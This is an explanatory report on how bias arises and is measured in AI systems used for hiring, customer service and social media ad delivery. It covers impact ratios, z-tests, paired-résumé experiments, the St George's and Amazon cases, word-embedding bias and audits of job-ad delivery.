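# Bias in AI Used for Hiring, Customer Service and Social Media: Where It Comes From, Why It Lasts and What Reduces It

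## What bias means in these systems and how it is measured

Bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how it treats people from different groups or in how well it works for them. Most research and law on bias concerns protected groups, which are people who share a trait that the law forbids discriminating on, such as race, sex, age or disability. Bias can have very different causes. A program may respond to a sign of someone's race, or it may apply a rule that mentions no group but still turns away far more women than men. Both can happen without anyone intending it.

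People made these decisions before software did, and experiments have found that they also treated some groups worse than others. A gap in an AI system's results should therefore be compared with the gap that recruiters or service staff produce when they do the same work.

### What the systems decide

A hiring screen sorts job applications before a recruiter reads them. It may work from a résumé, a form, a test or a recorded interview, and usually produces a score, a rank or a pass. The employer then sets a cutoff or invites people from the top of the list until the interview slots are full, so a small difference in score can determine whether a person reads the application. By September 2026, many American workers were applying through such screens, according to the essay *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). Burrows is a former chair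 of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law.

Customer service often uses several systems in a row. Speech recognition turns a caller's words into text. Chatbots answer questions, and many now use a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to read and write language. Routing software assigns each customer to a queue and an employee. After the call, other software may score the employee, and managers can use those scores to decide pay or dismissals. Errors in customer service software can therefore hurt staff as well as customers.

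A social platform ranks the posts in each user's feed, largely by predicting which ones the user will read, watch or respond to. Advertisers choose an audience for an advertisement, and the platform then chooses who within that audience sees it, a step known as ad delivery. Moderation software looks for posts that break the platform's rules and removes them, hides them or shows them to fewer people. Human reviewers check some cases.

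### Three kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is being denied an opportunity. For example, a qualified applicant gets no interview, or an employee gets no promotion because call-monitoring software gave them a low score. These outcomes are easy to count because each is a yes or a no.

A service can work less well for one group than for another without refusing anyone, which is called a quality-of-service gap. If speech recognition mishears one accent twice as often as another, every caller still gets an answer, so a count of refusals will not reveal the problem, though error rates or waiting times may. The same difficulty arises with human staff. *Racism in Customer Service*, published in Behavioral Scientist, describes a study in which researchers emailed thousands of US hotels from fictitious accounts to ask for restaurant recommendations. Some employees never replied, some sent a link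 to Google, and a few recommended tens of restaurants with their own comments. A count of replies would not distinguish the Google link from the annotated list. The researchers found that discrimination was widespread, often in forms too subtle to detect easily.

Unequal reach means that one group's posts are shown to fewer people, or that an advertisement open to everyone is shown mostly to some groups and not others. This is the hardest kind of bias for the people affected to notice. A rejected applicant at least knows that the job existed, while someone who never saw the advertisement doesn't know they missed it. Similarly, a person whose posts reached half as many readers as usual cannot easily tell whether the platform limited their reach or readers were less interested that week.

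A system that works less well for some people can also deny them opportunities, as when speech recognition garbles an applicant's answers in a recorded interview. Women also lose opportunities when they are never shown a job advertisement, but the employer's own records will not show this because those women never applied.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

AI researchers have borrowed two concepts of discrimination from US employment law. Disparate treatment means deciding differently about a person because of their group. Disparate impact occurs when a rule applied to everyone disadvantages a group without sufficient justification.

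*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) cites two lawsuits the EEOC brought in 2019 that illustrate the difference between disparate impact and disparate treatment. One alleged that the physical abilities test a trucking company gave all job applicants had a disparate impact on women. The other alleged disparate treatment by a retail chain, where employees at two stores had told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs.

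Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended (U.S. Code, 1964), sets the rules for proving each. It covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin; separate statutes cover age and disability. To prove disparate treatment, a complainant must show that the trait was a motivating factor in the decision, though it need not be the only one. An employer cannot use business necessity as a defense against a claim of intentional discrimination.

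Disparate impact cases follow steps that Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. The plaintiff identifies a particular employment practice and shows that it causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the employer can lose if the plaintiff identifies an acceptable alternative practice and the employer refuses to adopt it. When a machine scores résumés, the question for Burrows is whether the screen measures what the job requires.

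A system can easily pass a test for one kind of discrimination and fail a test for the other. Suppose a screen passes everyone who lives within ten miles of the workplace and rejects everyone else. Of 100 applicants from one group, 70 live that close; of 100 from another, 40 do. The screen makes no use of race, and two people at the same address always get the same result, so a test for disparate treatment that changes only the applicant's race finds nothing. Yet the screen passes 70% of one group and 40% of the other. Address is here a proxy, a permitted piece of information that reveals or tracks group membership. Whether the rule counts as disparate impact then depends on whether living nearby matters for the job. (If the employer chose the ten-mile limit in order to keep the group out, it is disparate treatment after all, but nothing in the pass rates would show that.)

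An employer could also equalize pass rates by giving one group a lower cutoff score. A comparison of pass rates would then show no disparity, even though people with the same score got different results because of their group. Title VII forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out some statistical methods of correcting bias in a hiring screen.

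### The impact ratio and the z-test

The usual measure of unequal outcomes is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants that a screen passes) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) set out the four-fifths rule, under which federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The legal standing of the Guidelines is now in dispute, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed them from its own hiring regulations in July 2026, but the ratio is useful regardless of their legal status.

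The ratio takes no account of chance. With few applicants, two or three decisions going the other way can move it a long distance. Analysts therefore add a significance test, usually the two-sample z-test, which compares the observed gap with the gap that luck would typically produce if both groups really had the same chance of passing:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If there were no real difference, z would be more than about 2 from zero less than 5% of the time, so analysts call a result beyond that point statistically significant. DCI Consulting notes that the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which audits companies that sell to the US government, endorsed the two-standard-deviation threshold and used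 z-tests as the primary measure in the vast majority of its settlements.

If a screen passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another, the impact ratio is 0.42 divided by 0.60, or 0.70, which is below four-fifths. Altogether, 102 of 200 applicants pass, so p is 0.51 and the formula's denominator is about 0.071. Dividing the 0.18 gap in pass rates by 0.071 gives a z of about 2.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 1% of the time.

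If a smaller employer passes 12 of 20 applicants from one group and 8 of 20 from the other, the impact ratio is 0.67, which looks worse. But z is only about 1.3, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in roughly a fifth of such comparisons. If two more people in the second group had passed, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the employer would have met the four-fifths rule.

Under the Guidelines, a large difference may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Agencies may then consider evidence from a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere. A sensible working definition of adverse impact is an impact ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant. The employer with 200 applicants meets that definition. The employer with 40 does not, though its screen may still be biased, because 40 people are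 too few to tell. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can also count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

When an automated screen passes most people, the impact ratio can be close to 1 even if one group is rejected far more often than another. If a screen passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, which compares pass rates. Yet the second group's rejection rate is five times the first's, at 10% compared with 2%.

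The stage of hiring an auditor examines also matters. Under the Guidelines, agencies start with the "bottom line", the selection rates for the whole process from application to job. If these show no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't examine the separate parts. An AI screen with a ratio of 0.70 could therefore escape attention if later interviews made up the difference. Title VII itself, however, refers to a "particular employment practice" and lets a court treat the whole process as one practice only if its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

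Selection rates also do not show why groups differ. One group's applicants may have had less relevant experience, or, as the Guidelines mention, a recruiting drive may have brought in an unusual set of candidates. The impact ratios that researchers calculated from real hiring records in 2025 and 2026 have the same limitation. An auditor can try to compare only applicants with similar qualifications, but the employer may have seen information that is missing from the auditor's data.

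### Paired tests and the human baseline in hiring

A paired test measures bias by experiment. The researcher submits applications or messages that are identical except for a signal of group, such as a name, and compares the responses. This is easy with software, because the researcher can submit the same résumé a thousand times. A human recruiter would notice two copies, so researchers vary the details and assign the names at random, which makes the applications equal on average. Either way, a consistent difference in responses can only come from the name.

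Earlier researchers sent matched pairs of actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to interviews. This was expensive, no two actors are quite alike, and the actors knew the purpose of the study, which might affect how they behaved. Paper applications avoid all three problems.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés to each. Within each pair, one résumé had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and checked them by asking people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested.

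Of 4,870 résumés, those with white names got a callback 9.65% of the time (about one in 10) and those with Black names 6.45% of the time (about one in 15). A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

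Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they measured callbacks, not job offers or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that people with distinctive names may not represent everyone in their group. A name might also suggest social class instead of race, although the researchers found little relationship between callbacks and the education of mothers who chose those names.

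Kline and colleagues repeated the experiment on a far larger scale, through the online job portals of 108 very large US companies. For each company they picked up to 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county, and sent each job up to four pairs of applications over several days. In each pair, one application had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They also randomly varied sex, age and other traits, and recorded whether the employer called, emailed or texted within 30 days.

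In an experiment with about 83,000 job applications, a distinctively Black name reduced the chance that an employer would contact the applicant by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25% for applicants with white names to 23%. The gap appeared in 12 of the experiment's 13 months. Being over 40 reduced the chance of contact by 0.6 points.

The average hides wide variation between companies. Most showed mild discrimination against Black applicants, but the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that those applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected no more than about one of them to be a false alarm. The average gap between men and women was close to zero only because some companies favored men and others favored women.

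The two experiments also have different results under the four-fifths rule. The callback rates from 2001 and 2002 have an impact ratio of 0.67 and would fail. The contact rates in the later experiment have a ratio of about 0.92 and would pass, even though the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (z is close to 7). Large companies may discriminate less, which would explain part of the difference. Part of it is also arithmetic. As Kline and colleagues point out, employers in their experiment contacted far more applicants overall, so a gap of similar size in percentage points made a smaller proportional difference. Two other recent experiments they cite found gaps of 2.6 and 2.4 points, or 17% and 23% of the Black contact rate, compared with 9% in theirs. Any comparison of an AI screen with "the human gap" should state whether it uses points or proportions, because the choice can change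 the conclusion.

The later baseline may not be purely human. These companies took applications through websites, and some may have used software to sort them. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little between the outside vendors that ran the hiring websites, which suggests that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between companies, though software could still have contributed to the average gap. Gaps were smaller at companies with centralized recruiting, where callbacks for different jobs came from the same phone numbers.

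Paired tests also miss disadvantages that work through proxies such as schools, addresses or work histories, because the researcher makes everything but the name equal. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses at random and found that applicants from wealthier or whiter neighborhoods got more callbacks. Real Black applicants are less likely to live in such neighborhoods, so they would lose callbacks for that reason too, but the 3.2-point gap between names does not include that loss. If an AI screen gives identical results for Emily and Lakisha, the test shows only that the screen does not react to the names. An audit of its selection rates for real applicants could still find a large gap.

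A paired test also covers only the stage of hiring and the kind of applicant the researcher chose. Kline and colleagues note that bias may appear only later in hiring, or among people with better or worse qualifications than the fictitious applicants.

### The human baseline in customer service

There is less evidence for customer service, and the main study did not use a paired test. *Racial Bias in Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2022) analyzed more than 57,000 complaints sent to major US airlines on Twitter. The complaints dated from 2014 and 2015, according to the Katz Graduate School of Business, where one of the researchers worked. Airline employees answered fewer than half of them, so they had considerable choice about whom to answer. The researchers used facial recognition to infer race from customers' profile pictures and text mining to help compare otherwise similar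 complaints.

*Racial bias in customer service* (Rui, 2024), a later account of the study, reports that employees replied to 49.5% of complaints from white customers and 44.78% of those from Black customers, a ratio of about 0.90 between the Black and white rates. The rate for Asian customers was 50.07%, almost the same as for white customers, and there was no significant difference for Hispanic customers. The Katz Graduate School of Business reports that Black customers were 12% less likely to get a reply than similar white customers.

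Researchers can make fictitious résumés equivalent, but real complaints differ. Black customers may have written about different problems, or worded their complaints in ways that employees were slower to answer. Gunarathne and colleagues therefore checked what happened when employees had no profile picture to go by, and the gap disappeared. It should have remained if the content of the complaints had caused it. This result makes it much more likely that employees were reacting to the faces they saw. The researchers therefore suggest an inexpensive remedy, hiding customers' profile pictures from the staff who answer them.

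The study counted whether customers got a reply, so it provides little evidence of how helpful the replies were. It also covers only one industry and one public channel, and it predates chatbots built on large language models by some years. Its remedy doesn't carry over directly to the software that now does this work. A text-only chatbot doesn't process a picture, but it can't work with the customer's wording hidden, and a speech recognition system can't work with the customer's accent hidden.

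## Hiring software that learned from past decisions, up to 2018

Long before employers used machine learning, people hoped that a computer would choose between applicants more fairly than a committee. Two assessors may disagree about the same form, and one assessor may judge it differently when tired, whereas a program applies the same rule to everyone. But the rule itself can be prejudiced, as a London medical school found out in the 1980s. Although the school was selecting students, its program imitated past human decisions, much as later hiring software did.

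### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s St George's rejected about three-quarters of its applicants based on their written applications. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor, wanted to automate this work and remove inconsistencies between assessors. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened the forms and wrote a program to mimic them. In 1979 both the program and the assessors graded the applications, and they agreed 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

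The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this in late 1986, when he walked past an office where an administrator was using the program. Collier (2020) recalls in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* that he asked the administrator to enter one candidate first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37. Higher scores were worse, and only the white man would have been called for interview. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties added together. This was in effect a paired test on a single application. The administrator had raised concerns two years earlier, and his manager had told him to keep them confidential.

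Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, then the UK's enforcement body for race discrimination law. The Commission published its findings on February 25, 1988, and a minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) puts the number at up to 60 non-white candidates in one year, so it is unclear whether the total includes white women.

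Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had only reflected existing bias and introduced no new bias. Its high rate of agreement with the panel makes this plausible but does not prove that the two were equally biased, because the 5% to 10% of cases in which they differed may have disadvantaged one group more than others.

An auditor who looked only at the "bottom line" of who enrolled would have missed the school's biased screen. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at another London medical school. Younge attributes this to clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results come out. Among non-white students, 37% had got in this way, compared with 11% of white students. Many applicants whom the school had passed over had earned the grades and got in through clearing.

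The Commission recommended that staff who use such a program find out what it contains, and that the national application form include a question about race so that schools could be monitored. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities required identifying them. Admissions bodies began collecting the information in 1990. St George's tried to contact people who might have been harmed and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

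### Where training lets bias in

Franglen wrote his rules by hand and adjusted them until the results matched the panel's. Later developers used statistics to derive the rules from data, usually through supervised learning. The developer gives a program the records of many past applicants or employees, each with a label such as "hired" or "rejected". The program finds the combination of details that best predicts the label, then uses it to score new applicants.

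In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained to the EEOC how this process can discriminate without anyone intending it. The testimony drew on their law article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), which became a standard account of the problem.

Developers train hiring software on past records, usually the employer's own. If the employer has hired few older people, the program has few examples of older people who did the job well. If those few had different qualifications from their younger colleagues, the program will learn mainly what success looks like among the young. The problem can perpetuate itself, because an employer that keeps choosing from familiar groups never finds out how people from other groups would have done. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2021) argue that supervised learning is designed to pick from groups with a proven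 track record, and that a good hiring process should also try out people from groups it knows less about.

Someone must also define a "good" employee in terms a computer can count. If the label is "hired", the program learns to predict recruiters' choices, including the prejudiced ones. Promotions and performance ratings depend on managers' opinions, and a program cannot detect that a manager underrated disabled staff who did as well as everyone else. Even an accurate record of performance can be misleading because, as Barocas and Selbst note, people may really perform worse in a workplace that is hostile to them.

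The choice of information can also put protected groups at a disadvantage. Employers like to use the reputation of an applicant's university because it is free to look up, although it may reveal little about the person's skills. Members of some protected groups are less likely to have attended a famous university, so screening by reputation will miss a larger share of the able applicants from those groups. More detailed information could identify these people, but employers may not want to pay for it.

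Finally, the employer's choice of cutoff can change the impact ratio even if nothing else changes. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one group averages 50 and the other 45. With a cutoff of 40, the screen passes 84.1% of the first group and 69.1% of the second. The impact ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer has fewer interview slots and raises the cutoff to 60, the screen passes 15.9% and 6.7%, and the ratio falls to 0.42.

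Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal prejudice in the past decisions a program learned from. A developer usually sets aside some of the past cases and checks how well the program predicts their outcomes. But the same people decided those cases, so a program that copies their prejudice will look accurate. The trial at St George's in 1979 had this flaw, since the school judged the program by how well it agreed with the panel.

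### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

Removing race or sex from the data prevents the program from using that trait directly, but the program can still use proxies for it.

Suppose an employer has had 2,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The recruiters favored group A, hiring 30% of its applicants and 15% of group B's. In group A, 80% of applicants had a feature that is irrelevant to the job, such as having played a certain sport at school, compared with 20% in group B. The recruiters ignored this feature, so within each group, applicants with and without it were hired at the same rate.

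| Past applicants | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Hired | 240 | 30 | 270 (27%) |
| Without the feature | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Hired | 60 | 120 | 180 (18%) |

A program given only the last column will score people with the feature higher, because they were one and a half times as likely to be hired. If the employer has only enough interview slots for the people with the feature, the program will pass 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.80, or 0.25, even though the program was not given anyone's group.

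The recruiters' own ratio was 0.15 divided by 0.30, or 0.50. Software that copies a biased process can make the disparity worse, as this screen did by turning the recruiters' preference into a strict rule.

The developer could delete this feature as well, but a résumé contains many others, which together can reveal the applicant's group even if each is only a weak clue. Suppose ten unrelated features each appear on 60% of résumés from group A and 40% of those from group B. No single feature would look suspicious, but each is 1.5 times as common in group A, so a résumé with all ten is about 58 times as likely to come from group A as from group B (1.5 to the tenth power).

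Some proxies also contain useful information. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company whose software predicted which employees would soon quit. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. Evolv knew that distance could be a proxy for race and chose not to use it, but other companies did. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how closely a predictor must track a protected group before it becomes a problem, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it. Disparate impact law does not settle this easily either. An employer has a good chance of defending a prediction that is accurate and concerns something that matters for the job.

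Computer scientists had by then begun to develop methods for removing such bias from the data or the scores.

### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The best-known example of a hiring program that learned bias is a project that Amazon began in 2014 and never turned into a finished product. Dastin (2018) reported on it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

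An Amazon team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, wanted software that could search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. It built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught each to recognize some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The team trained the models on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

By 2015 the company had realized that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave little weight to programming skills that nearly all applicants had, and favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

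The engineers edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but this could not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. As in the ten-feature example, other terms could act as proxies, and with 50,000 terms, many possible proxies remained.

The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results seemed almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It kept a much reduced version of the software for simple chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. One person told Dastin that a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity.

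Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. The article does not report how many candidates the tool rated, how large the penalties were, or what share of men and women it recommended, so no one can calculate an impact ratio from it.

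The article also leaves open what label the models learned from. If they learned to distinguish successful résumés from unsuccessful ones, the penalty for "women's" suggests that Amazon's recruiters had rejected a larger share of the applicants who used the word. If they learned to favor résumés like those Amazon usually received, the shortage of women among past applicants could have produced the penalty even if the recruiters had been fair. The case is good evidence that hiring software can learn to use proxies for sex, but it reveals little about how much women lose when employers use such software, because this tool was experimental and also failed at its basic task.

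### Associations learned from ordinary text

A program can also learn bias without seeing any hiring decisions. Software that reads résumés needs a way to represent what words mean, and developers often use a word embedding that someone else has built from a huge collection of text. An embedding turns each word into a long list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

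In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) tested whether these numbers also contain stereotypes. They used GloVe, a popular embedding built from 840 billion words of web text. Their test imitates the Implicit Association Test, a psychology experiment in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. Most people sort faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, which suggests they associate flowers with pleasantness.

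The version for embeddings replaces reaction time with the cosine between two words' lists of numbers, which is higher the more similar the words are. For each name or other target word w, the researchers calculated

s(w) = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words

They then compared two sets of target words, X and Y:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across both sets

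If d is zero, neither set is closer to the pleasant words than the other. The highest possible value is 2, according to an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016). To rule out chance, the researchers also calculated how often randomly dividing the same words into two sets would produce a difference as large.

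The embedding placed flowers closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size (d) of 1.50. It also reproduced every stereotype the researchers tested. White American names were closer than Black American names to pleasant words (d = 1.41). When the researchers repeated the test with most of the names from the résumé experiment in Boston and Chicago, d was 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (d = 1.81).

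Some of the learned associations were accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. This makes the problem harder to fix, because a developer cannot simply delete what is false. For example, most nurses may be women, but that is no reason to rate a man lower for a nursing job.

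Later researchers found weaknesses in the test. It only compares two groups with each other, so it does not show that either group has a negative association. In an example from *ML-EAT* (2024), the original test found a large difference in favor of young people's names over old people's (d = 1.21), but both sets of names were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

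Caliskan and colleagues warned that résumé screening might produce prejudiced results if it absorbed such stereotypes, but they did not test a hiring program. How much an association affects a score depends on how the rest of the program uses it. Their result meant that even an employer with fair records could introduce bias by using a standard software component. Large language models, which researchers began testing on job applicants in 2023, can pick up stereotypes in the same way.

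### The case for using software anyway

In the 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wrote that many people had assumed computation would be "pure and neutral". By then, the serious case for hiring software was only that, even with some bias, it could be better than recruiters, who were inconsistent and often biased themselves.

There was good evidence that employers were biased, including the résumé experiment in Boston and Chicago. Barocas and Selbst agreed that software could help by leaving individual recruiters less room to act on their prejudices, and that some companies' tools had already made workforces more diverse by finding skilled people without conventional credentials. They asked employers to use such software carefully, not to give it up.

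*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) also suggests that managers' judgment was often worse than a test score. It studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers but let managers overrule its recommendations. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions made worse hires on average, measured mainly by how long the workers stayed in the job. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Testing vs. Discretion*, workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. These results do not show whether the test treated groups more equally than the managers did, because a firm can reduce turnover while also hiring fewer people from a protected group.

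The chief executive of HireVue, which analyzed applicants' speech and facial expressions in recorded interviews, told Dastin that automation helped employers look beyond the same few universities. That was a reason to try the software, but not a measurement of its effects. A vice president at LinkedIn, which ranked candidates for employers, was more cautious and said he would not trust any AI system of the time to make a hiring decision on its own.

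Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, later worked out when software could be expected to improve on biased recruiters. It helps if the recruiters were inconsistent. If they rejected every applicant from a certain kind of school, the employer has no evidence of how those people would have performed. If they occasionally accepted one, the program can learn from how that person did and correct the recruiters' mistake. Without enough of this inconsistency, the program will preserve the bias or make it worse. The correction also requires a label that reflects how people performed after they were selected. Franglen's program had no such label because it was built to match the panel's grades, so it could not have detected the panel's mistakes.

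## Job advertisements that reach some groups and not others, from 2013

Bias can affect hiring before anyone applies, because platforms choose who sees a job advertisement. Researchers first noticed unequal delivery in ads about arrest records. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 names on two websites that carried Google's ads. Some of the ads suggested that the person had been arrested. Names given mostly to Black babies, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, produced these ads in 81% to 86% of searches on one site and 92% to 95% on the other. For names given mostly to white babies, such as Jill and Emma, the word "arrest" appeared in 23% to 29% of searches on one site and 0% to 60% on the other. The overall gap was smaller, and on the site with more ad traffic, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely than a white-identifying one to bring up an arrest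 ad. The ads appeared whether or not the company selling the records had an arrest on file for that name, so they could easily have misled an employer looking up an applicant.

Two years later, Datta and colleagues found that Google accounts set to female received fewer ads related to high-paying jobs. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) points out that neither study could separate the platform's own choices from competition between advertisers or the behavior of users. To separate them, researchers had to buy ads themselves, because then they knew exactly which audience they had asked for.

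### How an ad auction works

The advertiser supplies the text and image, chooses an audience, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as getting as many clicks as possible. Everyone who fits the chosen criteria is eligible to see the ad, but the budget usually pays for only some of them. Whenever one of these people reaches a space for an ad, the platform runs an instant auction among all the ads whose audience includes that person. On Facebook, which belongs to Meta, the ad with the highest total value wins:

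total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the response it wants. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this person is to respond, and the quality score rates the ad's text and image. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta bid for them. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Meta's software controls all three numbers and advertisers cannot see them.

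Suppose an advertiser bids $2 a click for a job ad, and the platform predicts that 1.0% of men and 0.8% of women will click on it. If we ignore the quality score, each showing is worth 2.0 cents for a man and 1.6 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 1.8 cents a showing, the job ad wins only the auctions for men, so no women see it, even though the platform predicted they would click four-fifths as often as men.

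In practice, predictions differ between people and rival ads differ between auctions, so the job ad would reach some women and miss some men. But a modest difference in predicted response can still become a large difference in who sees the ad. This can happen even if the platform has no data on users' sex, because past clicks can serve as a proxy.

Competition can produce the same result even if men and women are equally interested. If both click 1.0% of the time, each showing of the job ad is worth 2.0 cents. If other advertisers value a showing to a man at 1.8 cents and a showing to a woman at 2.2 cents, the job ad again reaches only men. An employer that bid $2.50 a click would reach both.

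### The effects of price and content

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran ads about careers in science and technology that they meant to be gender-neutral. More men than women saw them, even though women were more likely to click and Facebook had more female users, as Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) note in *Discrimination through optimization*. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women were more expensive to reach because other advertisers were competing for their attention.

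Ali and colleagues tested this by running the same ad to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw the ad at very low budgets and less than 45% at high budgets. This fits the price explanation, and it means a small employer's ad may reach proportionally fewer women than an identical ad from a large employer.

The researchers then kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the ad. Some ads about bodybuilding went to audiences that were over 80% male, and some about cosmetics went to audiences that were over 90% female. An ad that paired text about a stereotypically male interest with a stereotypically female image went mostly to women, in the same proportion as an ad in which everything was stereotypically female.

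Users' reactions to the images could have caused this, so the researchers made the images more than 98% transparent. People saw blank white squares, but a computer could still read the images. Facebook still delivered the "male" and "female" versions to significantly different audiences. Its software most likely classified the images and predicted who would be interested before users had reacted.

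Facebook reported the sex of an ad's audience but not their race, so Ali and colleagues inferred race from location. From North Carolina's voter records, they chose white voters in one set of areas and an equal number of Black voters in another, and uploaded the list as their audience. If Facebook reported a viewer in the first set of areas, that viewer was almost certainly white. They also ran ads with the areas swapped, in case the places themselves made a difference. About 10% of the ads went to people outside these areas, whose race the researchers could not infer.

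Ali and colleagues used these methods on ads for real jobs, all with the same targeting. In the most extreme cases, ads for jobs in the lumber industry went to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers went to an audience that was 85% female, and ads for jobs at taxi companies went to an audience that was 75% Black. The researchers said they could not tell from these results how Facebook delivered job ads in general.

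### Similar jobs with different workforces

A platform could reply that more men than women have experience in the lumber industry, and that it is showing jobs only to people qualified for them. US law may allow this. To test the argument, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann looked for pairs of jobs that needed similar qualifications but had different proportions of men and women.

For example, they advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, a grocery delivery service where more than half were women. They also compared software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweler. Both ads in a pair ran at the same time to the same audience, which was about half men and half women. If showing ads to women cost more that day, it cost more for both ads, so competition from other advertisers could not explain a difference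 between them.

The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021, asking both platforms to find people likely to respond. In all nine Facebook comparisons, the ad for the company or industry that employed a larger share of women reached an audience with a significantly larger share of women. On LinkedIn, only one of nine comparisons showed a barely significant difference. Chance alone would produce at least one such result in nine comparisons more than a third of the time.

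LinkedIn's results are encouraging, but the test could have missed a moderate skew. The researchers had to infer sex from county, and LinkedIn did not report the county for 31% to 44% of showings in one set of runs. Among showings with a reported county, women accounted for 49% for the Domino's ad and 54% for the Instacart ad. Each ad had fewer than 500 such showings, too few to distinguish this gap from chance (z is about 1.6).

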